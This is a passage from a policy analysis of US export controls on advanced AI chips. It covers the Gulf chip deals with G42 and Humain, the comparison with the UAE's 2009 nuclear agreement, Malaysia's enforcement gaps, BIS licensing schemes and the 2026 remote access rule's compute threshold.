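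This would give the agreement the remedy it seems to lack. It would work best while the campus is still growing and the UAE needs more chips more than it needs the freedom to misuse those it has. Chips already installed would keep running after a breach, so the penalty would be a smaller data centre in future. That is serious for a country that wants to be a global AI hub, but it might not deter a one-off diversion that officials expected to go unnoticed.

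### The nuclear comparison

The UAE has compared the chip safeguards to its nuclear agreement with the United States. Al Otaiba wrote in *US and UAE forge groundbreaking high-tech partnership based on AI* that strict safeguards in that 2009 agreement had given the UAE access to American civil nuclear know-how. The comparison is useful mainly because the nuclear agreement is much stronger.

American companies can export reactors and nuclear fuel only to countries that have signed a 123 agreement, named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 that lists its terms. The partner must guarantee that it won't use the material for weapons and must keep it physically secure. It needs American consent to pass the material to a third country or to reprocess spent fuel, which can yield plutonium. A state without nuclear weapons must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency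 (IAEA) on all its nuclear material, whether or not it came from the United States. If it tests a nuclear device or ends the inspections, the United States can demand its material back. Congress reviews each agreement before it takes effect and can block it by passing a joint resolution.

The UAE went further than the law required and gave up uranium enrichment and reprocessing on its own territory.

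| | UAE AI deal (2025) | Saudi AI deal (2025) | UAE nuclear agreement (2009) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full text public | Apparently not | Apparently not | Yes |
| Legally binding | Not established | Not established | Yes |
| Hard limit | 500,000 chips a year, from press reports only | None published | No enrichment or reprocessing in the UAE |
| Inspection | None published; G42's monitoring is voluntary | None published | IAEA inspectors |
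| Remedy | None published; BIS can withhold chips | None published; BIS can withhold chips | US can stop cooperation and, in some cases, demand material back |

Even under a 123 agreement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to license each export of a reactor or its fuel. The agreement sets the minimum that a country must accept before anyone can apply, and it puts the duty on the state as well as the company. For chips, the United States has a licensing system but no such minimum. Moving a controlled chip to another country requires BIS's permission, which resembles the nuclear consent right. But the chip's holder owes that duty under US law, and the host government has no treaty obligation to enforce it.

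Copying the nuclear model would be harder than it looks from the table. The IAEA has decades of practice in measuring nuclear material, and no comparable body exists for compute. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a container, but a company in Shenzhen can use a chip in Abu Dhabi remotely. The two governments signed the nuclear agreement in January 2009, signed a revised version that May under a new American president, and brought it into force in December. A chip agreement that took as long could be out of date by the time it took effect, because Nvidia releases a new generation of chips almost every year.

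These are good reasons against a literal copy, but none of them would stop the UAE from publishing its promises, accepting inspections or agreeing on a penalty for breach.

### A general rule that never came

A draft rule of March 2026 would have moved chips a little closer to the nuclear model by making a foreign government's promises a general condition of large purchases. For up to 100,000 chips, the host government would have had to give the US government assurances. For up to 200,000, American officials might also have visited the sites. Above 200,000 chips, the draft called for investment, as in the UAE deal.

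Under this scheme, a purchase of 35,000 chips, the size of G42's or Humain's, would have needed assurances from the buyer's government. Because the draft's limits counted chips, they would have allowed more compute with each new generation. The top tier's investment condition had nothing to do with security, even though it applied to the countries that wanted the most compute and so posed the largest risk if something went wrong. Investment may be worth having, and it might give the partner something to lose, but it does not help BIS find out who is using the chips.

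The administration dropped the idea of a general scheme. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule and would focus on new rulemaking instead. The UAE rule had taken effect four days earlier, and the law firm expects it to be the template if Washington offers other Gulf or strategic partners similar treatment.

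When each government negotiates its own deal, Washington can ask more of riskier partners, and a single worldwide rule does this poorly. But separate deals also make it harder to keep the terms strict, because every new partner will ask for what the last one got. If the terms stay secret, neither Congress nor the other partners can tell whether they are getting weaker.

### What Malaysia can enforce by itself

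Malaysia is an example of what a host government can do with its own law. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and many of its operators serve Chinese customers. BIS added Malaysia to the licence list in November 2026.

Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010 covers exports of sensitive goods. In July 2025 the trade ministry added a permit requirement for high-performance AI chips of American origin. According to the Jakarta Post, the requirement covers export, transit and transshipment. It therefore helps to stop smugglers from moving chips out of or through Malaysia, but a Chinese company that rents the same chips in Johor doesn't need a permit because it isn't exporting them.

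To address that problem, the Malaysian government needs to know who the operators' customers are, but in November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, admitted that his ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers based in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable because Malaysia had never required operators to disclose such information and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Tan added that colocation operators, which rent space and power to companies that bring their own servers, may not know who ultimately uses the compute.

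Johari is preparing a law to close part of the gap. Data centres would have to report, among other things, their electricity consumption and the number of AI chips they import, and the ministry would collect customer information in the process. The chip count would include only chips subject to US export controls. Malaysia would therefore have a register of American chips, which might be all that Washington needs, but not of total compute.

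The omission makes the electricity figures less useful. If a building drew far more power than its declared chips could use, an official might suspect undeclared Nvidia servers, but the operator could say the extra power went to Chinese processors it had no duty to report.

For at least the first months, Malaysian operators will answer directly to BIS under the remote access rule. Data centres that provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China have until about mid-February 2027 to obtain a US licence. Malaysia's separate data-centre bill, which the digital ministry is drafting, should reach parliament in 2027 if the cabinet approves it. Johari reminded operators that the US rule was already in force, but his ministry had not sent them an official notice because it was still asking Washington what the rule meant. Malaysian agencies were also still checking the local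 subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore company.

Malaysia's strongest written promise is in its trade agreement with the United States, which Donald Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed on 26 October 2025. The text, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), reads like a binding agreement. Under Article 5.2, Malaysia "shall" bring its own rules into line with "all unilateral export controls" that Washington has in force, and must stop Malaysian companies from undercutting them. It must also cooperate in restricting its nationals' dealings with organisations on the Entity List. In return, the United States "may" take this cooperation into account when administering its own export controls.

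The agreement sets no figure for chips and grants no inspection right, but a party that believes the other has broken a provision may act under its own domestic law, after seeking consultations "when practicable". For the United States, that would most naturally mean tariffs. Malaysia exported about 233 billion ringgit of goods there in 2025, so the threat would be real. On paper, this gives the United States a stronger hold over a host government than anything in the published Gulf statements.

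The clause may not be in force. The agreement takes effect 60 days after both sides certify that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. Thompson Hine's *U.S., Malaysia Sign Reciprocal Trade Agreement* (2025) noted that it still had to go to both legislatures. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs on which the agreement was based. Malay Mail's *Johari* (2026) quotes the minister as calling the agreement "null and void" and "not on hold".

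Later evidence is less clear-cut. The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026) cited reports that Malaysia had received no formal notice from Washington and was waiting for Washington's next move. In July, Malaysiakini's *Forced labour* (2026) reported that Malaysia had two years to meet US trade commitments on forced labour, the same period as in the agreement. Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026) reported that Johari was still negotiating over tariffs in late November and that talks were due to run into early 2027.

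A prudent BIS official would assume that Article 5.2 does not currently bind Malaysia. Attaching chip safeguards to a trade deal also proved risky, because a court ruling on tariffs, unrelated to semiconductors, put the export-control promise in doubt.

### Sovereignty and money

Malaysians objected to the agreement well before the court ruling. In *Malaysia's Trump Tariff Deal Part II*, Yin (2025) argued that it went far beyond tariffs, tied the country to American security policy and export controls, and risked reducing its freedom to set its own industrial policy. Zafrul Aziz, then trade minister, replied in parliament that the agreement was the best possible outcome for a trading nation facing its biggest partner. According to BRICS Info, he argued that Article 5.1, on matching American trade restrictions, contained "guardrails" and did not oblige Malaysia to adopt Washington's policies.

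Zafrul had a point about Article 5.1, under which Malaysia acts to address a "shared" concern and can negotiate the timetable, but his reply does not work for Article 5.2. Under that article, Malaysia acts "through its domestic regulatory process" but must align with all American export controls in force, including any that Washington adopts later without asking Malaysia. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*, published by Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry, summarises the clause generously, saying that the deal aligns standards "where possible" and does not compromise national laws or sovereignty.

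The objection matters less in practice for AI chips than for other goods. Malaysia can decline to copy American controls, but its companies will still need a BIS licence for Nvidia's best processors. By declining, it keeps the choice of whether to spend its own officials' time enforcing another country's rules. Data centres made up about 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, so its government has reason both to satisfy Washington, which controls the chips, and to avoid driving away the Chinese customers who rent them.

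Critics of the Gulf deals worry about the American side, which they say now has too much money at stake to punish a breach. The White House presented the AI agreement as support for a $1.4 trillion Emirati investment programme. G42 and MGX, another state-linked Emirati company, have invested in American firms including OpenAI and xAI. In the UAE rule itself, BIS said it intended to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX. An American official who wanted to cut off the UAE's chips would face opposition from companies that depend on Emirati capital and from Nvidia, which would lose the sales.

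The UAE replies that the commercial ties are themselves a safeguard. Al Otaiba argued that the direct involvement of leading American companies helps protect the chips from diversion, and he has said that his country is "not hedging" between American and other technology. The UAE would also lose heavily from a rupture, since its investments are in the United States and within reach of American law. The slow start in 2025 and 2026 is some evidence that Washington could still refuse, or at least delay, while the investment was on offer.

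That evidence comes from before delivery, when the United States had little to lose by refusing. In The National (2025), critics from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, warned that sending chips offshore would be hard to reverse. They are right about the hardware, since BIS can refuse only later shipments. As the UAE installs more chips, it has less reason to fear a cut-off, and American companies with servers on the campus have more reason to lobby against one.

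## Licensing the operator instead of the shipment

BIS can get commitments about a foreign data centre without the host government's signature by withholding chips until the company that wants them agrees. The company usually has more to lose from a refusal than its government does, and it controls what BIS cares about most, such as who can enter the building and who can open an account.

BIS has tried several versions of this bargain since 2024. The earliest was the most demanding on paper, and BIS has since abolished it.

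### The validated end-user programme

A validated end user is a company that BIS vets in advance, so suppliers can ship to it without applying for a licence each time. BIS had long used the status for factories in China and India, including the Chinese plants of the Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK hynix. In October 2024 it opened the status to data centres in any country where AI chips needed a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo.

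The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) sets out the procedure. The operator, or a supplier acting for it, had to give BIS the address of every site, the company's ownership, and any dealings with governments, armed forces or organisations on the Entity List. It had to explain why it needed the chips and how much compute each use required. It also had to describe its physical security, staff screening, activity logging and customer account setup, and how it kept Chinese equipment out of the building. BIS asked for the names of current and potential customers unless the law forbade disclosing them. Someone with authority to bind the company had to sign a statement accepting the restrictions and agreeing to on-site reviews by US officials.

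A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments made the decision. It weighed the operator's compliance record and could ask for a site visit before deciding. It also considered whether the host government had given Washington assurances about safe use of the technology. BIS told applicants that their governments would have to contact the Commerce and State Departments to give these assurances.

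If the committee approved, BIS sent the operator a letter listing the goods it could receive and the conditions it had to meet. BIS's examples of conditions included shutting out anyone who worked for an organisation on the Entity List, admitting US inspectors, and keeping the compute provided to organisations or countries of concern below set thresholds. The supplier needed a signed certification from the operator before the first shipment.

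The operator then had to report to BIS every January and July on the chips it held, when they had arrived and who had received them, how it was using its compute, and who its customers were. BIS could review the records on site and could change, suspend or revoke the operator's status.

The approval covered specific data centres. An operator could move chips only between its own approved sites in the same country, and needed separate permission to send them abroad. It also had to tell BIS promptly about any material change to the information in its application. An inspector would have arrived with a description of the building and a recent list of its chips, and could have asked about anything that did not match.

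One provision weakened the licence conditions. If BIS later dropped the licence requirement for a type of chip in the operator's country, the conditions on those chips lapsed, even for chips already delivered. BIS could still review the old records, but a diplomatic decision to move a country to a less restricted list could have immediately ended an operator's duties.

BIS expected about ten applications to the data-centre programme. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule split the programme into universal status, which covered many countries, and national status, which covered one, each with its own limits on computing power. There appears to be no public record of any data centre receiving the status in any form, and the remote access rule removed the data-centre programme in November 2026. The older programme for factories survives, according to National Law Review.

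In 2025 BIS withdrew the older programme's status from Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese plants because it no longer wanted foreign-owned factories there to receive American equipment licence-free. It did not accuse either company of a breach. The power to revoke helps enforcement only if companies believe that compliance will protect them, and BIS weakens that belief each time it revokes for other reasons.

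### Conditions that few people have read

Most large approvals for foreign data centres have instead come through individual licences, and their conditions are mostly secret. The Biden administration cleared Microsoft to send chips to a UAE facility in 2024 and planned to bar China, Chinese officials and anyone under sanctions from access, according to GZERO Media's *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE*, which drew on a report by Axios. Because this condition applies to users, Microsoft can only meet it by checking who they are.

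Microsoft also had its own assurance agreement with G42, signed in 2024. Microsoft told Reuters in May 2024 that it could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments. This is a real remedy, because courts in many countries will enforce a London award and Microsoft would not have to sue in the UAE. But only Microsoft can use it, and Microsoft owns part of G42 and earns money from the partnership, so a breach that embarrassed both companies might never reach an arbitrator.

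G42 wanted licences in its own name. In October 2025 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company could safely house and own the most advanced chips. The Trump administration had reportedly left G42 out of its first approvals, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Ownership matters because BIS can deal with Microsoft if Microsoft owns the servers, even in an Emirati building, but has to deal with G42 if G42 owns them.

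BIS licensed G42 and Humain that November, on security and reporting conditions that remain secret. G42 announced that its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of technical and compliance controls, would govern the chips. According to Fast Company Middle East, G42 developed this framework itself, and the Commerce Department and BIS approved it. If so, BIS has a written standard it could use to judge a breach, although outsiders cannot read it.

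By the spring of 2026 the framework was operating. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reported that the State Department tied continued Emirati access to "demonstrable security compliance" after the two governments met in March. The department added that G42 and its American partners were exploring a shared monitoring system as an additional mechanism. That wording suggests the monitoring went beyond what the licence required, which fits the American official's description of it as voluntary.

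Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a published floor plan or network diagram would help a thief. But the 2024 programme published its reporting dates, its inspection clause and the contents of its reports without endangering anyone, and BIS could do the same for G42 and Humain.

### A list of names for the UAE

In July 2026 BIS wrote the names of approved recipients into the regulations. A supplier can now send AI chips to the UAE without a licence if the final recipient and all the end users are on the list. The Federal Register text approves:

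- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, though not state-owned companies or government contractors
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027

A company that wants to join the list writes to BIS. The secretary of commerce must consult the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser and decide within 30 days, which leaves little time for a site visit. The Defense and Energy Departments, which helped decide on validated end users, have no stated role.

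BIS gave no criteria for companies that apply to receive AI chips. It did give criteria, such as compliance capabilities and track record, for companies that apply to use Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception for other sensitive goods. The eight American companies can use this exception to bring in thermal cameras for their data centres.

The rule sets no limit on how many chips or how much TPP any recipient can receive. It does not require recipients to report what they receive, give BIS a customer list, follow a security plan or admit inspectors. It also does not tie the chips to a particular building. The address entries for G42 and Core42 are marked "reserved", and a note allows delivery to any of their addresses in the country. The note refers to Strategic Trade Authorization, which neither company has, so the reference is probably a drafting slip. That exception requires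 the buyer to sign a statement before the first shipment, whereas this rule does not require G42 to sign anything before taking delivery of a rack of B300s.

BIS may well have private terms with G42. The conditions on the November 2025 approval presumably still cover the chips that G42 bought under it, unless the end of the licence requirement released G42 from them, as it would have for a validated end user. The UAE rule does not address whether the conditions still apply to those chips, or whether they also apply to chips that G42 buys without a licence.

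An approved operator is still subject to the worldwide controls on who uses the chips and for what, such as the Entity List and, since November, the remote access rule. BIS added no further such controls for the UAE in return for licence-free access.

The requirement that all end users be on the list probably does not cover customers who rent compute, because a cloud company sells mostly to outsiders and the exemption would be almost useless if every tenant needed approval. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a tenant that uses most of a data centre. WilmerHale reports that BIS said in November that a company using more than half of a site's compute can count as its "primary" remote end user, although BIS was discussing companies from restricted countries. The largest planned cluster in Abu Dhabi avoids this problem, because G42 is building it for OpenAI and both are on the list.

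### What is left of the yearly ceiling

The rule contains neither the reported limit of 500,000 chips a year for the UAE nor the reported one-fifth share for G42. Before July, BIS could have enforced a cap by refusing any licence that would have exceeded it, and the 35,000-chip approvals were caps of this kind. Listed companies no longer have to apply for a licence, so BIS has no application to refuse and no running total to check. If the UAE imported 700,000 chips next year, it would exceed the reported limit, but no company would have broken the rule.

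The two governments could still keep to the number between themselves, but someone would have to count the chips. Officials could add up the customs declarations that suppliers file for chips leaving the United States. Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi never pass through American customs, and the rule does not require anyone to report them. BIS could ask Nvidia and AMD for their figures. BIS estimated that its changes for the UAE, which also cover many other goods, would eliminate about 50 licence applications a year and save $950 in paperwork. Any of those applications for chips would have given BIS a quantity and a buyer.

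For now, Nvidia's production capacity and the campus's power supply limit imports more tightly than the reported ceiling of 500,000 chips. The campus's first 200 megawatts can power only a fraction of that number. The danger comes later, when the campus has several gigawatts, because the only ceiling anyone has mentioned comes from a press report.

The expiry date encourages G42 to stockpile chips, much as the four-month gap before the AI Diffusion Rule's compliance date encouraged stockpiling. G42 has about nine months of licence-free access and does not know whether it will have access afterwards. Its reported annual share would come to roughly 74,000 chips over that period, but there is no quantity limit, so it can buy as many as it can pay for and power. The rule does not require G42 to give up or switch off chips when its approval ends.

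### Becoming a "U.S. company"

In the introduction to the UAE rule, BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 must apply for fresh approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Under the binding note, however, their approval expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, even if they have become U.S. companies.

BIS did not define "US company". Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM for *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) that they had never seen such a clause and did not know whether to take it seriously. G42 might need only to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake to American owners. The article also raises a middle course, in which G42 would put its most sensitive business under US control with a separate board.

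On 15 July, five days after the rule took effect, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In September, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks on a majority stake. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* links that report to G42's earlier concessions and argues that each won the company only a permission with an expiry date. G42 told EnterpriseAM that it already had American shareholders and US-based entities and would comply with all applicable requirements, but it would not discuss its corporate plans.

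Registering a company in Delaware would take days but change very little, because a Delaware subsidiary of an Abu Dhabi group counts as Emirati under BIS's headquarters test. A majority sale would change more, but the UAE would lose control of the company it has chosen to lead its AI industry.

The expiry date is the strongest enforcement tool in the rule, because BIS can let the approval lapse without proving a breach. Oddly, BIS has tied renewal to G42's ownership instead of its conduct. G42 could lose access for being Emirati even if it ran its data centre faultlessly, or keep access despite running it carelessly if it sold shares. Making renewal depend on an audit would give the company a reason to run the data centre well between now and April.

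### Southeast Asia and Brazil

Nationality also matters in the licence requirement that BIS imposed on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in November 2026. BIS decides applications case by case, and considers how well the host country's export controls work and how much its government cooperates on enforcement. An operator with excellent security could therefore lose an order because of its government's record, which it can do little to change except by lobbying.

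American operators are exempt. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the exemption applies if the final recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. Because only one of the two has to qualify, this is looser than the UAE rule, which requires every end user to be on the list. Read literally, the exemption could cover an American recipient whose servers a local company will use, although BIS might treat this as evasion.

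In return, BIS gets a monthly report. The exporter, reexporter or transferor must file it, as Morrison Foerster notes, so the duty usually falls on the seller. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the transaction date. It is due on the first business day of the following month, so a sale made on Monday 30 November had to be reported by the next day.

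These reports are the best count of chips that BIS has set up for any licence-free destination. Because they include TPP and quantity, an official could use a spreadsheet to add up the computing power American companies have taken into Malaysia. The November rule restated the UAE licence requirement and its exception for approved recipients, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), but the monthly reports are required only under the exemption for the five countries. BIS will therefore know more about Microsoft's purchases for Johor than about G42's for Abu Dhabi. The reports will not show who rents the compute in either place, or whether the chips are still there a year later.

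| | Data-centre programme (2024) | G42 and Humain licences (2025) | UAE list (2026) | Exemption for US companies in five countries (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity limit | None in the 2024 rule; ceilings added in 2025 | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s each | None | None |
| Reports | Operator, twice a year | Required, but contents secret | None in the rule | Supplier, monthly |
| Customer list | Yes, unless law forbids it | Not published | No | No |
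| Consent to inspection | Yes, in advance | Not published | No | Not a stated condition |
| Expiry | None fixed | Not published | 6 April 2027 for G42 and Core42 | None fixed |

### Whom a condition binds

The exporter normally applies for an individual licence, so it is primarily responsible for the conditions and has to pass them on to the buyer. BIS can easily enforce its rules against a company such as Nvidia. But Nvidia has no control over a server after selling it, and can hardly be blamed if the buyer gives a prohibited user access two years later, unless Nvidia had reason to expect this.

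The operator is the better target because it can prevent the breach. US law treats it as bound, and the 2024 programme strengthened this with a signed undertaking. If the company has no property or staff in the United States, BIS can fine it for a proven breach but may not be able to collect. BIS can more dependably cut off supplies and put the company on the Entity List.

Enforcement is easier when the operator has a parent company in the United States. American courts can reach the parent's bank accounts and buildings, prosecutors can charge its managers, and officials can subpoena its emails about the data centre in Johor without asking a foreign government for help. The parent also has other business to lose, often including government contracts. This is a good reason to treat American operators differently, and probably the best argument for the exemption in the five countries.

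A US headquarters makes punishment easier, but it does not make a breach visible, and an American cloud company earns as much from a Chinese tenant as a Malaysian cloud company does. BIS seems to accept this, because the remote access rule has no exception for data centres run by American companies. G42 also shows that American and foreign operators are less distinct than the rules suggest. It already has entities and investments in the United States that a court could reach, but the people who run it live in Abu Dhabi and would still be there if it incorporated in an American state.

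Government agencies are the hardest recipients to bind. The UAE rule gives the Emirati armed forces the same licence-free access as Amazon. If a ministry misused its chips, it would have wide immunity in US courts, and BIS could respond only with diplomacy and the threat to stop supplies.

### When local law gets in the way

An operator that makes promises to BIS must still obey the law of the country where it operates. The 2024 programme allowed for this by letting applicants leave out their customers' names if the law prohibited disclosure. Privacy and bank-secrecy laws could both have that effect, and a host government could pass a new law to protect its operators' customers. Confidentiality agreements, which many Malaysian operators have signed, are a weaker excuse for withholding names because they are contracts that an operator could renegotiate.

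An operator can agree to inspections by American officials, but the officials still need the host government's permission to do official work on its territory. The government can also order the operator to hand over data or compute to state security services, and a condition in a US licence would be no defence in a local court.

When the two legal systems conflict, the operator will usually obey the one that can penalize it more heavily. American judges can order a company within their jurisdiction to produce records it keeps abroad even where foreign law forbids disclosure, though they weigh the foreign interest first. A US cloud company would have to take such an order seriously. A local company with no American assets would probably follow local law and accept the risk of losing future chips.

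In the November rule, BIS tried to make host governments share that risk by warning that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. The warning applies to evasion of that rule, so it covers remote access and the five-country licences but not the private conditions in G42's or Humain's approvals. These measures would also punish a whole country, including operators that kept their promises and could not change its laws or policing.

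## Limiting who may rent the compute

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them. The headquarters test covered the company's purchases anywhere in the world, but a data centre in Johor could buy the chips and sell time on them over the network. In those years Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review attributes this mainly to data centres that served customers in China.

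The remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts such rentals by requiring the data centre's suppliers to get a licence above a threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP. BIS reviews applications case by case, and none of its usual licence exceptions applies. Below the threshold, a Chinese company can in most cases keep renting as before. BIS does not check tenants itself, so the control works only if chip sellers question operators and operators question their customers.

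### What a seller has to find out

A seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge", when it ships, that the data centre is over the threshold or will be. BIS attached a note on the information it expects sellers to collect. A sale should go roughly like this:

1. The seller obtains information about the operator's know-your-customer checks, in enough detail to show BIS.
2. The seller makes sure the checks cover whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly.
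3. The seller and the operator consider whether any customer is acting for someone else. If a Japanese firm rents compute to train models for a company in Shenzhen, or supplies finished models to it, BIS can treat the compute as provided "for" the Shenzhen company.
4. They add up the TPP that restricted-country companies can use.
5. If the total is above 12 million, the seller applies for a licence. Otherwise it ships the chips and tells the buyer that a later change to a restricted use would need BIS's authorisation.

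If the operator cannot or will not provide the information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use, and the seller must resolve the doubt or get a licence before shipping. Without this presumption, an operator with a large Chinese tenant could withhold the information by citing a confidentiality agreement, and the seller could truthfully say it had not been told about the tenant.

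Chip makers have good reason to comply. A seller with more orders than chips loses little by turning away an operator that won't answer, and it risks a penalty by shipping. But the presumption doesn't address false answers. An operator that provides a complete but false customer list has given the seller what BIS asked for, and the seller usually has no right to inspect the operator's accounts.

### Counting to 12 million

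The threshold applies to the chips that restricted-country companies can use, however big the data centre is. National Law Review converted it into hardware:

| Hardware | Amount that crosses 12 million TPP |
| --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 758 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers |
| AMD MI325X | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 334 chips, or 5 GB200 racks of 72 |
| Nvidia B300 | 223 chips, or 4 GB300 racks of 72 |

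WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". Under the AI Diffusion Rule, one customer could have bought more than twice that amount every year without a licence.

Suppose an operator in Norway, where most buyers need no licence, runs 1,000 GB300 racks. Each rack has a TPP of 3.888 million, so the site has about 3.9 billion, and the threshold is 0.3% of that, or about 11.7 million. A Chinese games studio rents two racks, and the Oslo subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker rents one. Their three racks are within the threshold. If the studio rents another rack, the total rises to 15.6 million, which is over the threshold.

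The operator now needs a licence for the studio's extra rack, and its suppliers need one before they send more AI chips to the site. Read literally, the suppliers' duty applies no matter who will use the new chips. If the operator orders 200 racks for Norwegian universities, the supplier needs a licence for all 200 because of four racks elsewhere in the building. An operator that wants to grow therefore has a strong reason to stay under the threshold.

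The sum assumes that the studio and the carmaker share one allowance. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that BIS has not clearly resolved this. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers to access for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in others. If each customer had its own allowance, 333 Chinese companies with three racks each could fill all but one of the site's 1,000 racks without a licence. BIS is very unlikely to have intended that, so a careful operator will count such customers together.

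Nobody could spot four racks in a thousand from outside the building. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but 223 B300s need less than half a megawatt at the ratio of 500,000 chips to a gigawatt that Soliman used for Abu Dhabi. So BIS and the chip seller have to rely on the operator's customer records. If a clerk in Norway has entered the carmaker's subsidiary as a local company, the total after the studio's expansion still comes to 11.7 million TPP, and everyone involved believes the site is compliant.

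Aggregate TPP also does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips, because it is the sum of their peak ratings. A customer that rents three GB300 racks for three years stays under the threshold, while one that rents four for an afternoon exceeds it.

Counting a customer's chips is harder when the customer does not have its own racks. Cloud companies often share machines among many customers and move work between buildings, as Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out. An operator could count the chips a customer has reserved, the most it has ever used at once, or the whole pool it could draw on, and these totals can differ widely. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises companies to document their counting method.

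BIS also adds up access across "linked data centres", which are sites with a physical or digital network connection that lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single unit. If the Norwegian operator ran a second site in Finland as part of the same pool, two racks for Chinese customers in each country would together cross the threshold.

Whether sites count separately depends on how they operate, so two buildings with the same owner but separate systems would apparently count as two. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the compute that serves restricted-country customers from the rest. Under this definition, an operator with ten sites that operate separately could supply almost 120 million TPP to Chinese customers. It would give up the efficiency of pooling its chips, and BIS might well call the arrangement evasion.

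### The exemption for recommender systems

Chinese retailers and social media companies use AI chips to choose which products or videos to show each user. BIS exempted compute for these "commercial recommender systems" because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. The system must exist exclusively to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, and the arrangement must be reported to BIS. A system that generates new content does not qualify, so a shopping app that also used the system to write product descriptions would lose the exemption.

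The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless trade, but it depends on what customers do with the chips, and know-your-customer checks are much better at establishing who customers are. The same H100 can rank videos or train a language model, and the operator may not be able to tell which it is doing without inspecting the customer's work. The report to BIS will at least record the customer's claim, which would help if BIS later had to show that the customer had lied.

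### When the customers change

An operator could take delivery of the chips when it has no Chinese customers and sign several the following week. If those customers took it over the threshold, BIS would count the change of use as an in-country transfer, and the operator would need a licence of its own. In the Norwegian example, the operator makes the transfer when it gives the studio its extra rack.

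Operators that were already over the threshold when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep those customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that operators must hold the licence by then, not just have applied for it. Public comments on the rule close on 19 January, which would leave BIS only four weeks to act on them before the deadline, so most operators will have to apply while the terms are still unclear.

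BIS warned that operators who miss the deadline would "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift. An operator that buys no new chips and signs no new customers seems to make no export or transfer, so it may not be breaking the rule by continuing to operate. Its punishment would be losing future chip supplies, which is a serious threat to an operator with half-built data halls. But an operator with a full building and a long lease to a Chinese customer might keep collecting rent until its chips are obsolete.

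### The 50% test and the past

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also reinterpreted an older control in a way that affects deals companies made years ago. The headquarters test in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) applies to chips "for an entity" from a restricted country. Most readers took that phrase to mean a company that bought or received the chips.

In the introduction to the remote access rule, BIS wrote that the control "is not, and has never been limited" to such recipients. According to Holland & Knight, BIS reads "for" as covering chips that a restricted-country company bought through someone else, as well as chips in a data centre where such a company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning it uses more than 50% of the site's total compute.

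The 50% test adds little for future deals. At any site with more than 24 million TPP, half the compute exceeds the new threshold, so the older control matters mainly at sites of up to six GB300 racks. It may also apply to some recommender systems, since BIS wrote the exemption for them into the new control. A Chinese retailer renting most of a site for such a system could therefore still need a licence under the older control.

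The reading matters far more for past shipments. If it is right, anyone who knowingly shipped chips since November 2023 to a data centre that mainly served one Chinese company needed a licence. BIS advises companies in that position to report themselves. If a Chinese company had planned to rent 501 of the Norwegian site's 1,000 racks, about 1.9 billion TPP, a supplier that knew of the plan when it shipped without a licence would have broken the law under this reading.

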